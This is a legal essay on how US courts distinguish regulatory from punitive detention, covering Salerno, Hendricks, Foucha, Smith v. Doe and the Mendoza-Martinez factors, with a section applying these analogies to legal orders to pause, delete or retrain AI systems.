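# Regulatory versus Punitive Detention: United States v. Salerno, Kansas v. Hendricks and the Pausing of AI Systems

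## Confinement without conviction and why its legal label matters

Preventive detention is confinement meant to prevent future harm, whereas imprisonment after a conviction punishes a past crime. The federal government and all fifty American states use preventive detention. Courts permit it on the ground that it is regulation rather than punishment, and much of the law on the subject concerns how to tell the two apart.

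A single jail can hold both convicted prisoners and people awaiting trial. In the 1970s the main purpose of the Metropolitan Correctional Center, a federal jail in New York City, was to hold people awaiting trial, but other inmates could make up between 40 and 60 per cent of its population on a given day. They included convicted prisoners, some of whom did service work there during short sentences. Suppose that two people live on the same corridor of such a jail. One is a convicted robber serving a sentence. The other is awaiting trial, and a judge has refused release after finding that no conditions would keep other people safe, a power that the Bail Reform Act of 1984 gave to federal judges. Both are locked up, but their rights differ, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Bell v. Wolfish* (1979), a case that inmates of the New York jail brought over their living conditions. The government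 may punish the robber, so long as the punishment is not "cruel and unusual" under the Eighth Amendment, but it may not punish the detainee at all, because no court has yet found the detainee guilty.

The lower courts in *Bell* treated this as a large advantage for the detainee. The jail had filled beyond its planned capacity, and officials had put double bunks in rooms meant for one person. The lower courts reasoned that people whom the law presumes innocent should suffer no restriction beyond confinement itself without a "compelling necessity". The Supreme Court reversed. It held that the presumption of innocence allocates the burden of proof at a criminal trial and has no bearing on a detainee's rights before the trial begins. The detainees did have a right not to be punished, but the Court found that sharing a room was not punishment in a jail that nearly all of them left within sixty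 days. A detainee's protection therefore depends on what counts as punishment, and much less on whether anyone has proved a crime.

The government also needed less proof to hold the detainee than to imprison the robber, whose guilt it had to prove beyond reasonable doubt. To hold the detainee, it needed probable cause to believe that the person had committed a crime and "clear and convincing" evidence of danger, which is a lower standard than the one for guilt.

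### The main American forms

Under the working definition in *Preventive Detention in American Theory and Practice* (Klein and Wittes, 2011), detention is preventive if it does not follow from a criminal conviction and the government undertakes it to prevent some future harm. This includes keeping a person locked up for the public's safety after they have finished a sentence, because the conviction no longer authorizes the confinement.

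Four forms of confinement without conviction matter most here. Pretrial detention keeps a person charged with a crime in custody until trial, to ensure they appear or to protect others. Civil commitment is court-ordered confinement of a person found dangerous because of a mental condition, and some states also use it for sex offenders who have already served their sentences. Quarantine separates people with a communicable disease from everyone else. Immigration detention holds noncitizens whom the government is trying to deport or has refused to admit.

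Klein and Wittes add the wartime detention of enemy soldiers and enemy nationals, the holding of material witnesses who are not themselves charged, and protective custody for people such as the severely intoxicated. Writing in 2011, they found far less quarantine and psychiatric detention than in earlier decades, and more detention of sex offenders and immigrants. The law is currently least settled on immigration detention. In June 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether the government may hold noncitizens for prolonged periods without a bond hearing, at which a judge considers release on bail (Fritze, 2026, *Supreme Court to decide if migrants detained for months must receive bond hearings*). In October it took up a Trump administration policy that could deny bond hearings to tens of thousands of immigrants, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court to hear dispute over Trump's mandatory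 detention policy* (2026).

In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), which upheld detention for dangerousness under the Bail Reform Act, the Court wrote that "detention prior to trial or without trial is the carefully limited exception". Klein and Wittes regard this view as civic mythology. They point out that many powers to detain without conviction are older than the Bill of Rights, and that legislatures have more often narrowed broad old powers than created limited new ones. Their history is persuasive as a description of practice, but it gives less support to the idea that danger alone justifies detention, and they do not claim that it does. They note that many detention laws also require a further fact about the person, such as a diagnosable mental illness. Much of the later case law concerns what happens when that fact is missing or weak.

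### The constitutional terms

People who challenge preventive detention in American courts rely on a few constitutional rules, the broadest of which is due process. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law", and the Fourteenth Amendment applies the same words to the states. Courts read two separate limits into "due process of law".

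Procedural due process requires the government to follow fair steps, such as giving notice and holding a hearing, before it takes away a person's life, liberty or property. A state would violate this requirement if it committed a woman to a psychiatric hospital on a doctor's letter without giving her a chance to answer it, even if the doctor were right about her.

Substantive due process limits what the government may do to a person, however fair the procedure. In *Salerno*, the Court described it as barring conduct that "shocks the conscience" or interferes with rights basic to ordered liberty. For example, a state would violate substantive due process if it gave a mentally ill man a fair hearing, found him harmless, and kept him in hospital anyway.

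Two further constitutional rules apply specifically to punishment. The rule against double jeopardy prevents the government from trying or criminally punishing someone twice for the same offence, so a state cannot prosecute a burglar again for the same burglary after he has served his prison term. The ban on ex post facto laws prevents the government from punishing an act retroactively or raising its punishment after someone has committed it, so a statute passed this year could not double the prison term for last year's frauds. Both rules came up in *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), where Kansas used a new commitment statute for the first time against Leroy Hendricks, a prisoner with a long history of molesting children who was about to be released. Hendricks argued that the state was punishing him again, under a law that did not exist when he committed his crimes. The Court ruled against him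 because it classified the commitment as civil.

The last two terms describe how broadly a challenger attacks a law. A facial challenge is to the law as written, and an as-applied challenge is to how the law works in one person's case. Anthony Salerno, whom prosecutors described as the boss of the Genovese crime family, and his co-defendant brought a facial challenge, arguing that the government could never jail an arrestee merely to prevent future crimes. An arrestee whose trial was repeatedly delayed would be bringing an as-applied challenge if he argued that a second year in jail had turned his lawful detention into punishment.

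A facial challenger has to show that "no set of circumstances exists under which the Act would be valid", which the Court in *Salerno* called the most difficult kind of challenge to win. When such a challenge fails, the law is valid for at least some people. The Court expressly declined to decide when a particular detention might last so long that it becomes punitive. The holding in *Salerno* is therefore narrower than the general approval of detention for dangerousness that readers sometimes take it to be.

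### What turns on the classification

With a few old exceptions, such as a judge's power to punish contempt of court on the spot, the government may not punish anyone without a criminal conviction. It may, however, detain a person without a conviction if a court accepts that the detention is not punishment. In *Salerno* the Court held that detention alone does not show that the government has imposed punishment. Judges look instead to what the legislature intended and to considerations such as those the Court listed in *Kennedy v. Mendoza-Martinez* (1963).

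Suppose a man has just completed a ten-year sentence for rape, and the state wants to keep him confined under a new statute. His physical confinement might be the same whether a court calls it punishment or civil commitment. If the court calls it punishment, the state cannot hold him, because he has already served his punishment for that crime, the statute was passed after he committed it, and no jury has convicted him of anything since. None of these objections applies if the court calls it civil commitment. The state then has to show by clear and convincing evidence that he is mentally ill and dangerous, and it may keep him for as long as both remain true, which could be longer than any sentence for his original crime.

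The classification is usually decisive, but a civil label does not by itself make confinement lawful. Terry Foucha, the petitioner in *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), had entered a couple's home with a revolver and fired at police. A Louisiana court found him not guilty by reason of insanity and committed him to a psychiatric facility. Four years later a doctor testified that Foucha had recovered from a drug-induced psychosis and was "in good shape" mentally. But Foucha had been in several fights and had an antisocial personality, which the doctor did not consider a mental disease. The doctor said he would not feel comfortable certifying that Foucha was not dangerous. Louisiana law required Foucha to prove that he was not dangerous, and he could not, so the court returned him to the facility.

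The justices could all agree that Louisiana was not entitled to punish Foucha, whom it had acquitted, but they ruled only by five votes to four that it could not hold him for non-punitive reasons either. The majority worried that if a personality disorder and a record of violence justified indefinite confinement, a state could hold any number of convicts after their prison terms on the same basis. The country would then be "only a step away from substituting confinements for dangerousness" for a system that locks people up for proven crimes. Justice Kennedy, in dissent, thought the majority had applied the wrong body of rules. He considered Foucha's a criminal case and thought the state had ordinary and traditional reasons for holding a man who had done what Foucha did. *Foucha* therefore places a real limit on civil confinement, but Justice O'Connor, who supplied the fifth vote, wrote separately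 to say that a more carefully drawn law might survive.

### Pausing an AI system

Legal scholars have recently begun to apply this body of law to artificial intelligence. If AI systems had rights, a government order to switch off a dangerous one might resemble either a quarantine or a criminal sentence. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel warns in *Debatable AI Persons* that even partial legal protections for AI would hamper safety measures such as shut-off, confinement and involuntary modification. Alexander and Simon (2026) disagree in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*. They argue that American law already has ways to restrict a dangerous person's liberty for public safety, and they propose involuntary commitment, quarantine and pretrial detention as models. If they are right, any weakness in those models would carry over to the law on AI.

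The answer also depends on what the government orders. A pause suspends a system's operation but keeps its weights, the numerical values produced by training, and its state, the stored information about what it was doing when it stopped, so that someone can later resume it from the same point. Deletion permanently destroys both. Alexander and Simon call the means of pausing a system an off-switch and the means of deleting it a kill-switch, and they compare deletion to the death penalty. On their account, a paused system loses its liberty but continues to exist, in something like dreamless sleep. Human detention offers no close parallel, since prisoners experience their confinement and age during it.

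Advocates of pausing AI systems cite Anthropic, an AI developer that has committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This shows that storage is affordable, but the commitment as they describe it covers only weights and would not preserve the state of a system interrupted mid-task. They also concede that a pause that never ends is equivalent to deletion, so they want reviews at fixed intervals.

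Retraining differs from both. It changes the weights through further training so that the system behaves differently. Alexander and Simon liken it to the psychiatric treatment that courts sometimes impose on human patients, and they expect it to be controversial. It can be undone only if someone has kept a copy of the earlier weights. An order to pause a system and retrain it before release therefore contains two measures, and a justification for the pause does not automatically cover the retraining.

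United States law does not recognise any AI system as a person with constitutional rights, so any discussion of an AI system's own rights is hypothetical. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), a law review article, argues for changing the law to give AI systems rights. Alexander and Simon do not claim that any current system meets the criteria for personhood that they discuss, and they note that several states have enacted or proposed statutes denying legal personhood to AI. Under present law, the rights that a pause order could infringe belong to people and companies, above all the company that owns the system.

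## The seven Mendoza-Martinez factors and how courts use them

The factors that courts use to separate punishment from regulation come from a case about citizenship. In 1944 Congress passed a law that automatically, without a trial, took citizenship away from Americans who left the country or stayed abroad to avoid military service in wartime. Mendoza-Martinez, a citizen of the United States and Mexico, had gone to Mexico in 1942 and admitted that he went only to escape the draft. He returned in 1946, pleaded guilty to draft evasion and served a sentence of a year and a day. About five years after his release, the government moved to deport him, arguing that he had lost his citizenship while in Mexico.

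The Supreme Court heard his case together with that of Cort, a Boston-born doctor. Cort was working in England in 1953 when his draft board ordered him to report for induction, and he did not go. In 1959, while living in Prague, he applied for an American passport. Officials refused because they believed he had forfeited his citizenship under a later version of the same law. No court had convicted him of anything, and he had no other nationality.

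Both men won, by five votes to four. Writing for the majority in *Kennedy v. Mendoza-Martinez* (1963), Justice Goldberg said that Congress had used the loss of citizenship as a punishment, which it could not do without a criminal trial and safeguards such as notice, a jury and a lawyer. To explain how courts recognise punishment, he listed seven considerations from older cases and warned that they "may often point in differing directions". He was convinced that they would show the law to be punitive, but he did not work through them because he thought the congressional history had already settled the question.

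That history began in 1865, when Congress took citizenship rights from deserters and from men who fled the Civil War draft. Both supporters and opponents called the measure a penalty. The Attorney General who proposed the 1944 law cited the 1865 law as precedent, and the senator who managed the bill said that draft evaders "should be penalized in some measure". Goldberg found no mention of any other aim, such as keeping up soldiers' morale.

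Justice Stewart, in dissent, thought the law did serve morale, because soldiers would otherwise see other men escape their duty by leaving the country. Justice Brennan replied that taking away an evader's citizenship could raise morale only by showing soldiers that the evader had suffered for what he did. He called this retribution, and added that on Stewart's reasoning the stocks and the rack would not count as punishment either. The difficulty Brennan identified has lasted, because almost any punishment has some useful effect that a government can name as its purpose.

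### What each factor looks for

Because the Court did not apply its own list in 1963, later judges had to work out what each factor meant. Several of the examples below come from Chief Justice Rehnquist's opinion in *Hudson v. United States* (1997), a case about three Oklahoma bankers whom a federal regulator had fined and barred from banking. Others come from Montana's tax on illegal drugs, which the Court struck down in 1994 as the equivalent of a second prosecution. The seven questions, in plain words, are these:

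1. Does the measure restrain people, or disable them from doing something? Imprisonment is the plainest restraint. The bankers' exclusion from their industry did not count as one, because the Court thought it nowhere near as severe as prison.
2. Have people historically regarded the measure as punishment? Banishment is an old punishment, and losing one's citizenship resembles it. Money penalties have a long civil history, since federal law has allowed the government to collect them through civil proceedings since 1789.
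3. Does the measure apply only to people who had a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call *scienter*? The 1944 law covered only those who went or stayed abroad for the purpose of avoiding service. The banking regulator could fine someone who had acted in good faith.
4. Does the measure promote retribution or deterrence, the traditional aims of punishment? Congress took citizenship from draft evaders because it thought they deserved to lose it. The bankers' fines would also deter others, but the Court did not regard deterrence alone as a sign of punishment, because the fines helped to keep banks stable.
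5. Is the conduct already a crime? Montana collected its tax only after arresting the owner of the drugs for the same conduct. Voting in a foreign election, on the other hand, was no crime, and in 1958 the Court upheld a law that took away citizenship for it as a regulation of foreign affairs. It later abandoned that ruling.
6. Does the measure have a rational connection to some purpose other than punishment? Federal penalties for oil spills went into a fund that paid for cleaning them up. Montana's tax raised revenue, but a higher criminal fine would have raised it equally well.
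7. Is the measure excessive for that other purpose? Montana's tax was "remarkably high". In *Helvering v. Mitchell* (1938), by contrast, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted a 50 per cent addition to the tax bill of a man accused of fraud, even though a jury had acquitted him, because the money reimbursed the government for its expense and loss.

### The intent-effects test

In 1980 the Supreme Court made the factors part of a two-step inquiry. In March 1975, oil had escaped from a pit at a drilling site that L. O. Ward leased near Enid, Oklahoma, and reached a creek. Ward reported the spill, as federal law required, and the Coast Guard assessed a $500 "civil penalty" against him. He argued that the government had forced him to incriminate himself, which the Fifth Amendment forbids in a "criminal case". A federal court of appeals applied the seven factors and agreed with him.

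The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *United States v. Ward* (1980). Under what is now called the intent-effects test, a court first decides whether the legislature meant to create a civil measure or a criminal one. If the legislature meant to punish, the inquiry ends there. If it meant the measure to be civil, the court considers whether the measure's purpose or effect is so punitive that it negates this intention, using the seven factors as a guide. At this second step the challenger must produce "the clearest proof", a phrase the Court took from a 1960 case about social security benefits.

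The majority found the first step easy because Congress had called Ward's penalty civil and placed it next to a criminal penalty for failing to report a spill. At the second step, it thought the only factor that helped Ward was that an 1899 statute had already made his conduct a crime. It gave even this factor less weight because Congress had put the criminal and civil penalties in separate statutes seventy years apart.

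Other judges applied the same list to the same $500 penalty and disagreed. The court of appeals had thought the penalty retributive and possibly excessive. Justice Blackmun, who agreed with the majority's result, answered that the penalties helped to pay for clean-ups and that there was no evidence they were excessive. Justice Stevens, in dissent, saw a sign of retribution in the Coast Guard's disregard for a company's good faith and prompt efforts to clean up. Yet a penalty that applies regardless of good faith looks less like punishment under the factor concerned with a guilty state of mind, so the same feature of a law can count on both sides.

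A challenger has two chances under the *Ward* test, but both depend heavily on what the legislature wrote. At the first step, courts ordinarily defer to the legislature's stated intention. The legislature can show a civil aim by using the word "civil" or by leaving enforcement to an agency, which Rehnquist treated as enough unless other evidence rebutted it. At the second step, a challenger with a moderately strong case still loses. If the sponsors of the 1944 citizenship law had called it civil and talked only about troop morale, the government would have had a much better chance of saving it under *Ward*.

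Some justices doubted that the Court actually applied the "clearest proof" burden. In a separate opinion in *Hudson*, Justice Breyer called the phrase misleading and pointed to the Montana case, in which the Court had simply weighed the factors. Justice Souter would have kept the phrase but read it to require more proof from a challenger when the signs of a civil measure are stronger.

### From Halper to Hudson

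For eight years the Court allowed a different approach in double jeopardy cases. Irwin Halper had submitted 65 false claims to Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, each overcharging it by $9. A court sentenced him to two years in prison and fined him $5,000. The government then sued him under a civil statute that imposed a penalty of $2,000 for each false claim, or $130,000 in total, although his fraud had cost it only $585.

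In *United States v. Halper* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a civil penalty far out of proportion to the government's loss would punish Halper a second time. The Court accepted that the statute was civil, but it looked at the statute's effect on Halper in particular. It reasoned that a penalty so far beyond what would compensate the government could serve only retribution or deterrence. This made one factor decisive, which was whether the penalty was excessive in relation to a non-punitive purpose.

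Eads (1990), in *Separating Crime From Punishment*, expected the decision to disrupt the enforcement of environmental, securities and tax law, where governments often seek both civil penalties and criminal convictions. In *Hudson*, the regulator concluded that the bankers had arranged loans to third parties whose real beneficiary was John Hudson, the chairman of two small banks. The bankers settled in 1989, each paying between $12,500 and $16,500 and agreeing not to return to banking without regulators' permission. Three years later prosecutors charged them with crimes over the same loans, and they relied on the decision to argue that they had already been punished.

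The Court rejected that argument and disavowed the method it had used in *Halper*. Rehnquist objected that *Halper* had skipped the question of whether the sanction was criminal at all, had given one factor controlling weight, and had examined the sanction imposed on one man instead of the statute as written. He also thought the approach unworkable because every civil penalty deters to some extent, so a rule that exempted only purely compensatory sanctions would exempt none. He then applied the *Ward* test and found very little evidence that the fines and bans were criminal. Sardegna's *No Longer in Jeopardy* concludes that the Court in effect overruled its earlier analysis.

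Justice Stevens agreed that the bankers should lose but saw no emergency. The majority had cited seven recent appeals as examples of the novel claims that *Halper* had encouraged, but the appeal courts had rejected the double jeopardy claim in all seven. This weakens the argument that the old rule was causing serious disruption. The majority's argument about deterrence was stronger, since regulators could hardly do their work if every penalty with a deterrent effect blocked a prosecution. Its solution disadvantages people like Halper, for whom an ordinary statute produces an extreme result. They can still rely on other constitutional limits, such as the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines, but the seven factors no longer help them much, because a court applies them to the statute "on its face".

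### Alaska's sex-offender registry

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith v. Doe* (2003) illustrates the factors more fully. The case concerned a 1994 Alaska law that required sex offenders to register with the authorities, even if they had been convicted before the law passed. A person convicted of one less serious sex offence had to confirm their details every year for fifteen years. A person convicted of an aggravated sex offence, or of more than one sex offence, had to do so every three months for life. Alaska published most of the information online, including each offender's name, photograph, address, employer and crime.

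Two men who had sexually abused children and left prison in 1990 argued that the law was an ex post facto punishment. Six justices ruled for Alaska. The majority found a civil intent at the first step because the legislature had named public protection as its main interest. Justice Souter, who cast the sixth vote but did not join the majority opinion, thought the evidence of intent was more mixed. The legislature had not called the law civil, had put the registration duty in its code of criminal procedure, and had required judges to include it in their written judgments.

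At the second step, the justices answered the seven questions as follows.

| Factor | Majority | Souter and the dissenters |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Offenders could move house and change jobs without anyone's permission. | Stevens compared the duties to parole. Ginsburg stressed humiliation and ostracism. |
| History | Colonial officials shamed offenders face to face, whereas Alaska only spread accurate information, most of it already public. | Souter and Ginsburg saw a resemblance to the old shaming punishments. |
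| Guilty state of mind | This deserved little weight. | None of them relied on it. |
| Retribution and deterrence | Many regulations deter crime, and the length of registration was reasonably related to the risk of reoffending. | Ginsburg saw signs of retribution, because a past crime triggered the duties whether or not the person was still dangerous. |
| Conduct already criminal | This deserved little weight, since a law about reoffending has to start from a past offence. | Stevens thought it telling that the law burdened everyone convicted of these crimes and nobody else. |
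| Alternative purpose | Public safety was a legitimate purpose, and the law's connection to it was a "most significant" factor. | Ginsburg accepted that the purpose was legitimate. |
| Excess | The means were reasonable, and a state may make rules for offenders as a class. | Ginsburg thought the law went much too far, because nobody could shorten the period by reforming. |

The sharpest factual dispute was over restraint. The majority noted that the lower court had found only one case in seven years in which an Alaskan offender suffered hostility and lost business after his details became public. It added that employers and landlords could have discovered a conviction through a background check, so the harm came from the conviction rather than the register. Souter cited evidence from other states of evictions, lost jobs, threats and arson. He also argued that a state sends a new message when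 it singles out certain convictions and publicizes them with a warning.

Souter's argument is the stronger one. The majority itself said that the register could work only if the public had wide access to it. If neighbours learn something from the register that they would not otherwise have known, the state is at least partly responsible for how they react. This makes the restraint more serious than the majority acknowledged, though it does not prove that the register is a punishment, since a useful warning can also do harm.

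Justice Ginsburg relied on the history of one of the two men, John Doe I, to argue that the law was excessive. After his release he had completed a treatment programme, remarried and started a business. A court had found him rehabilitated, partly because psychiatric evaluations put his risk of reoffending very low, and had given him custody of a minor daughter. Alaska would still publish his details for life. The majority replied that a legislature need only make a reasonable choice, not the best possible one, and cited research on child molesters who reoffended as late as twenty years after release. That research supports long registration for the group, but it does not justify the state's refusal to reconsider individual cases.

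The burden of proof mattered as much as the factors did. The majority concluded that the challengers could not show that the law was punitive, "much less by the clearest proof". Ginsburg would not have required such proof, because she thought the legislature's intention was unclear. She weighed the factors neutrally and found the law punitive, and Justice Breyer agreed with her. Souter also declined to apply the heavy burden and read much of the evidence as Ginsburg did, but he found the two sides roughly equal. He voted for Alaska only because courts normally presume that a state's law is constitutional.

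### Factors without fixed weights

No rule sets the weight of each factor, and the Court has changed the weights from case to case. Excess was decisive in *Halper*, but in *Hudson* the Court said that no single factor should control. That the conduct was already a crime counted heavily against Montana's drug tax, less in *Ward*, and hardly at all in *Smith v. Doe*. Justice Stevens, by contrast, made criminal conviction central to his test in *Smith*. He would call a measure punishment if it severely limits liberty, applies to everyone who commits a particular crime, and applies to nobody else. Its results are easier to predict than those of seven unweighted factors, but a legislature could avoid the test by applying the measure to a few people without convictions as well.

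Courts still reach predictable results at the extremes. In January 2026 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that restitution under the Mandatory Victims Restitution Act, which convicted offenders must pay to their victims, is criminal punishment (Congressional Research Service, *Ellingburg v. United States*, 2026). According to Levin's *When Money Becomes Punishment*, Congress had labelled this restitution a penalty, and judges could order it only at sentencing, after a conviction. Mann, in *Justices hold that restitution requirements imposed on federal convicts can't be ratcheted*, thought the result so obvious that the opinion broke no new ground. At the other extreme, a law is likely to survive if it has a civil label, an agency to enforce it, a plausible safety purpose and no physical restraint. In both situations the result is predictable mainly because of the legislature's choices,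 and less because of the seven factors.

Cases between these extremes are much harder to predict. Lower courts have applied the same factors as the majority in *Smith v. Doe* and found some stricter registries punitive. In the 2026 restitution case, Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, criticised the Court's reliance on labels and on what he called "multifactor tests". Dechert's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds MVRA Restitution Constitutes Criminal Punishment* explains that he would return to an older understanding of punishment as a coercive sanction that takes away life, liberty or property to redress a public wrong, whatever the legislature calls it. This would bring many civil laws under the ex post facto ban and remove the incentive to relabel punishments, but courts would still have to decide whether a measure redresses a past wrong or prevents a future one.

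That decision is especially difficult for detention. Jail is the clearest example of restraint and has long been used as a punishment, but the government may also have a strong protective reason for using it. If courts gave restraint and history much weight, they would classify most preventive detention as punishment. In *Salerno*, the Court used only the last two factors. Unless Congress had expressly intended to punish, the Court asked whether the detention was rationally connected to another purpose and whether it was excessive for that purpose. Severity can still matter when a court decides whether detention is excessive. In *Smith v. Doe*, the majority allowed Alaska to register offenders without assessing each one, but it distinguished *Hendricks*, where individual assessment was appropriate because confinement was so great a restraint.

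## Pretrial detention as regulation in United States v. Salerno

*Salerno* is the main authority for jailing people before trial because they are dangerous. Chief Justice Rehnquist based his majority opinion on two recent decisions, one about jail conditions and the other about the detention of children.

The test came from *Bell v. Wolfish*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that a restriction on a pretrial detainee is not punishment if it is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and officials have expressed no intention to punish. If the restriction is arbitrary or purposeless, a court may infer that its purpose is punishment. A jail may therefore lock detainees in their rooms at night to prevent escapes. As a contrasting example, the Court described loading a detainee with chains and throwing him into a dungeon. This might ensure that he appeared for trial, but officials have so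 many milder ways to do so that a court could conclude they meant to punish him.

The inmates in *Bell* accepted that the government could hold them to make sure they stood trial. The Court left open whether any other purpose could justify detention before trial. Five years later, in *Schall v. Martin* (1984), it answered that question for children. Gregory Martin was fourteen when New York police arrested him over a robbery involving a gun. According to Oyez, an online archive of Supreme Court cases, prosecutors asked a judge to hold him because of the gun, his evident lack of supervision and a lie he had told about his address, and the judge agreed. Martin began a class action, arguing that the city was punishing young detainees before anyone had found them guilty. Two other fourteen-year-olds and 31 more young people joined him.

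The New York law in *Schall v. Martin* applied to children between 7 and 16 and allowed detention for up to 17 days, as Justice Marshall noted in his dissent. A judge had to find a "serious risk" that the child would commit another crime before the next court date. The lower courts ruled for the children, but the Supreme Court reversed, 6–3. It held that judges could make such predictions from experience, even though the variables involved are hard to list in full, and that appeals and other later review could correct mistakes in individual cases. The majority also thought that children have a weaker claim to liberty than adults because they are always in someone's custody. That left room to argue that the government could not detain adults on the same grounds.

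### What the Bail Reform Act requires

Congress passed the Bail Reform Act in 1984 in response to what a Senate committee called "the alarming problem of crimes committed by persons on release". Until then, federal judges had mainly asked whether an arrestee would come back for trial. The Act also requires them to consider whether the arrestee would endanger anyone in the meantime.

The current version of the Act, in the U.S. Code's *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* (2024), makes detention the last of several options. A judge must first consider releasing the person on a promise to return, and then on the least restrictive conditions that would protect the public and ensure that the person appears in court. These can include a curfew, a ban on contacting an alleged victim, drug treatment, or supervision by a relative or other responsible person. The judge may not set bail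 so high that the person stays in jail because they cannot pay it. The judge may order detention only if no combination of conditions would be enough.

Prosecutors can ask for a detention hearing only in certain cases. One ground is a serious charge, such as a violent crime, an offence that carries life imprisonment or death, or a drug offence with a maximum sentence of ten years or more. Other felonies qualify if the person already has two convictions for crimes of that kind. The Act also allows a hearing when there is a serious risk that the person will flee, obstruct justice or threaten a witness.

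The hearing takes place at the arrestee's first appearance before a judge, unless one side asks for more time. The arrestee has a right to a lawyer, and the court must appoint one if the arrestee cannot afford it. The arrestee may testify, call witnesses and cross-examine any witnesses who appear. But the ordinary rules of evidence do not apply, and either side may present information "by proffer", meaning that a lawyer summarises what the evidence would show. Prosecutors can therefore make much of their case without calling witnesses whom the defence could question.

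The judge considers the charge, the strength of the evidence, the person's history and the danger that release would pose. Clear and convincing evidence must support a finding that nothing short of detention would protect the public. The judge must put the findings and reasons in writing, and the detainee can appeal quickly. The judge may reopen the hearing at any time before trial if important new information emerges.

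If there is probable cause to believe that a defendant committed a serious drug offence or one of several other listed crimes, the Act instead requires the judge to presume that no conditions of release would be adequate. The defendant may rebut this presumption. Courts have generally read it as requiring the defendant to produce some evidence in favour of release, while the government must still persuade the judge that detention is necessary.

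### Anthony Salerno and Vincent Cafaro

Police arrested Salerno and his co-defendant, Vincent Cafaro, on 21 March 1986. The 29-count indictment alleged 35 acts of racketeering, including fraud, extortion and conspiracy to murder. Prosecutors asked a federal court in New York to hold both men, arguing that no conditions of release would keep other people safe.

Most of the government's evidence at the hearing came from conversations that investigators had recorded with a court's permission. Prosecutors said the recordings showed that Cafaro was a captain under Salerno in the Genovese family, and that both men had used violence to support its illegal businesses. They also said two trial witnesses would link Salerno personally to two murder conspiracies. Salerno challenged the witnesses' credibility and offered character witnesses and a doctor's letter about a serious illness. Cafaro dismissed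 the recordings as "tough talk" and presented no evidence.

The judge ordered both men detained, reasoning that the family's businesses would fail without constant attention, so its leaders had a strong incentive to keep running them after their arrest. Because running them routinely involved beatings and murder, the judge considered the danger "self-evident". This prediction rested on the role that each man allegedly played in a continuing organisation. In that respect the case was unusually favourable to the government, because a judge has much less evidence when predicting whether a young man charged with one robbery will commit another.

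The men appealed, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled in their favour, two to one. It accepted that a court could detain a defendant who was likely to flee or to intimidate witnesses, because such detention protects the trial. But it reasoned that criminal law holds people responsible for what they have done, and that substantive due process forbids the government to take away someone's liberty completely as a means of preventing future crimes, however short the detention or fair the hearing. The court held that *Schall* did not help the government, because an adult has a stronger interest in liberty than a child. Every other federal court of appeals that had considered the Act had upheld it, so the Supreme Court agreed to settle the disagreement.

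### The majority's argument

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. The government had never claimed that it could punish people before trial, so the majority first had to explain why detention under the Act was not punishment.

The Court began from the premise, established in *Bell*, that detention is not always punishment. The remaining questions were whether Congress intended the detention as punishment and, under the last two *Mendoza-Martinez* factors, whether it served another purpose and was excessive in relation to that purpose.

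The majority then found that Congress had meant to prevent crimes by people on release. It relied on the Senate committee's report, which treated detention as a solution to a social problem, not as a penalty for dangerous people. The Court had already recognised public safety as a legitimate purpose in *Schall*. This point was easy for the government to win because it can nearly always cite a safety purpose.

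The majority's argument therefore depended mostly on the last premise, that detention under the Act was not excessive. The majority pointed to four limits in the Act. Each had exceptions, and Congress later widened one of the limits.

| Limit | What the majority relied on | Where the limit gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Serious charges | Prosecutors could seek detention for danger only in cases involving the most serious crimes. | In 2006 Congress added other felonies, including any that involves possessing a firearm. |
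| Prompt hearing | A detainee could have a hearing at the first court appearance. | The government can obtain a delay of three working days, or more for good cause, while the person stays in jail. |
| Length | The Speedy Trial Act set what the majority called "stringent" time limits. | The time limits exclude several kinds of delay. |
| Housing | The Act required officials to keep detainees apart from convicts. | Officials need do so only "to the extent practicable". |

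After concluding that the detention was regulatory, the majority still had to decide whether it violated substantive due process. Salerno and Cafaro had argued that the Due Process Clause put up a "wall" that no government interest could surmount. Rehnquist answered that the government could already detain many people without a conviction, including enemy nationals in wartime, dangerous noncitizens awaiting deportation, mentally ill people who endanger others, defendants unfit to stand trial, and arrestees who might flee. He was willing to concede a general rule against detention without a finding of guilt, but thought it had enough exceptions that the Act was hardly new.

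The Court then weighed the individual's interest in liberty against the public interest. It called the interest in liberty "fundamental", but held that a sufficiently weighty public interest could override it. The public interest was unusually strong in this case because the government had to prove that someone already facing a serious charge posed "an identified and articulable threat". Congress had also found that people arrested for these crimes were far more likely than others to commit dangerous acts afterwards.

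The list of exceptions gives the government only limited help. Most of the people on it have some feature that the law treats as a special reason for control, such as mental illness or allegiance to an enemy state. A sane adult citizen awaiting trial has no such feature apart from the charge. Detention for risk of flight does apply to ordinary adults, but it exists so that the trial can take place. The list defeats the argument about a wall because it shows that the Constitution does not forbid all detention without conviction, but it does not show that the Court had previously allowed detention of this kind.

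The majority rejected two further arguments more briefly. The men claimed that the hearing procedures were too weak, but because this was a facial challenge, the majority needed to find them adequate only for "at least some" defendants. The men also argued that refusing bail because of danger violated the Eighth Amendment, which forbids excessive bail, because it was like setting bail at an infinite sum for a reason unrelated to flight. The majority replied that the Amendment's text does not guarantee bail in every case, and that Congress may pursue aims other than preventing flight.

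Because the two men brought a facial challenge, they did not ask the Court to decide whether the government had proved enough to hold them. The majority took no view on parts of the Act that were irrelevant to their case, and its opinion did not discuss the presumption in drug cases.

### The dissents

Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Brennan, accused the majority of choosing to "merely redefine any measure which is claimed to be punishment as 'regulation'", after which the Constitution no longer prohibited it. He imagined that Congress found that unemployed people commit a large share of violent crime and that much of this crime happens at night, and then let courts impose a dusk-to-dawn curfew on anyone without a job. Marshall argued that the curfew would be a valid regulation under the majority's reasoning, because Congress did not mean to punish the unemployed and public safety is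 a legitimate goal.

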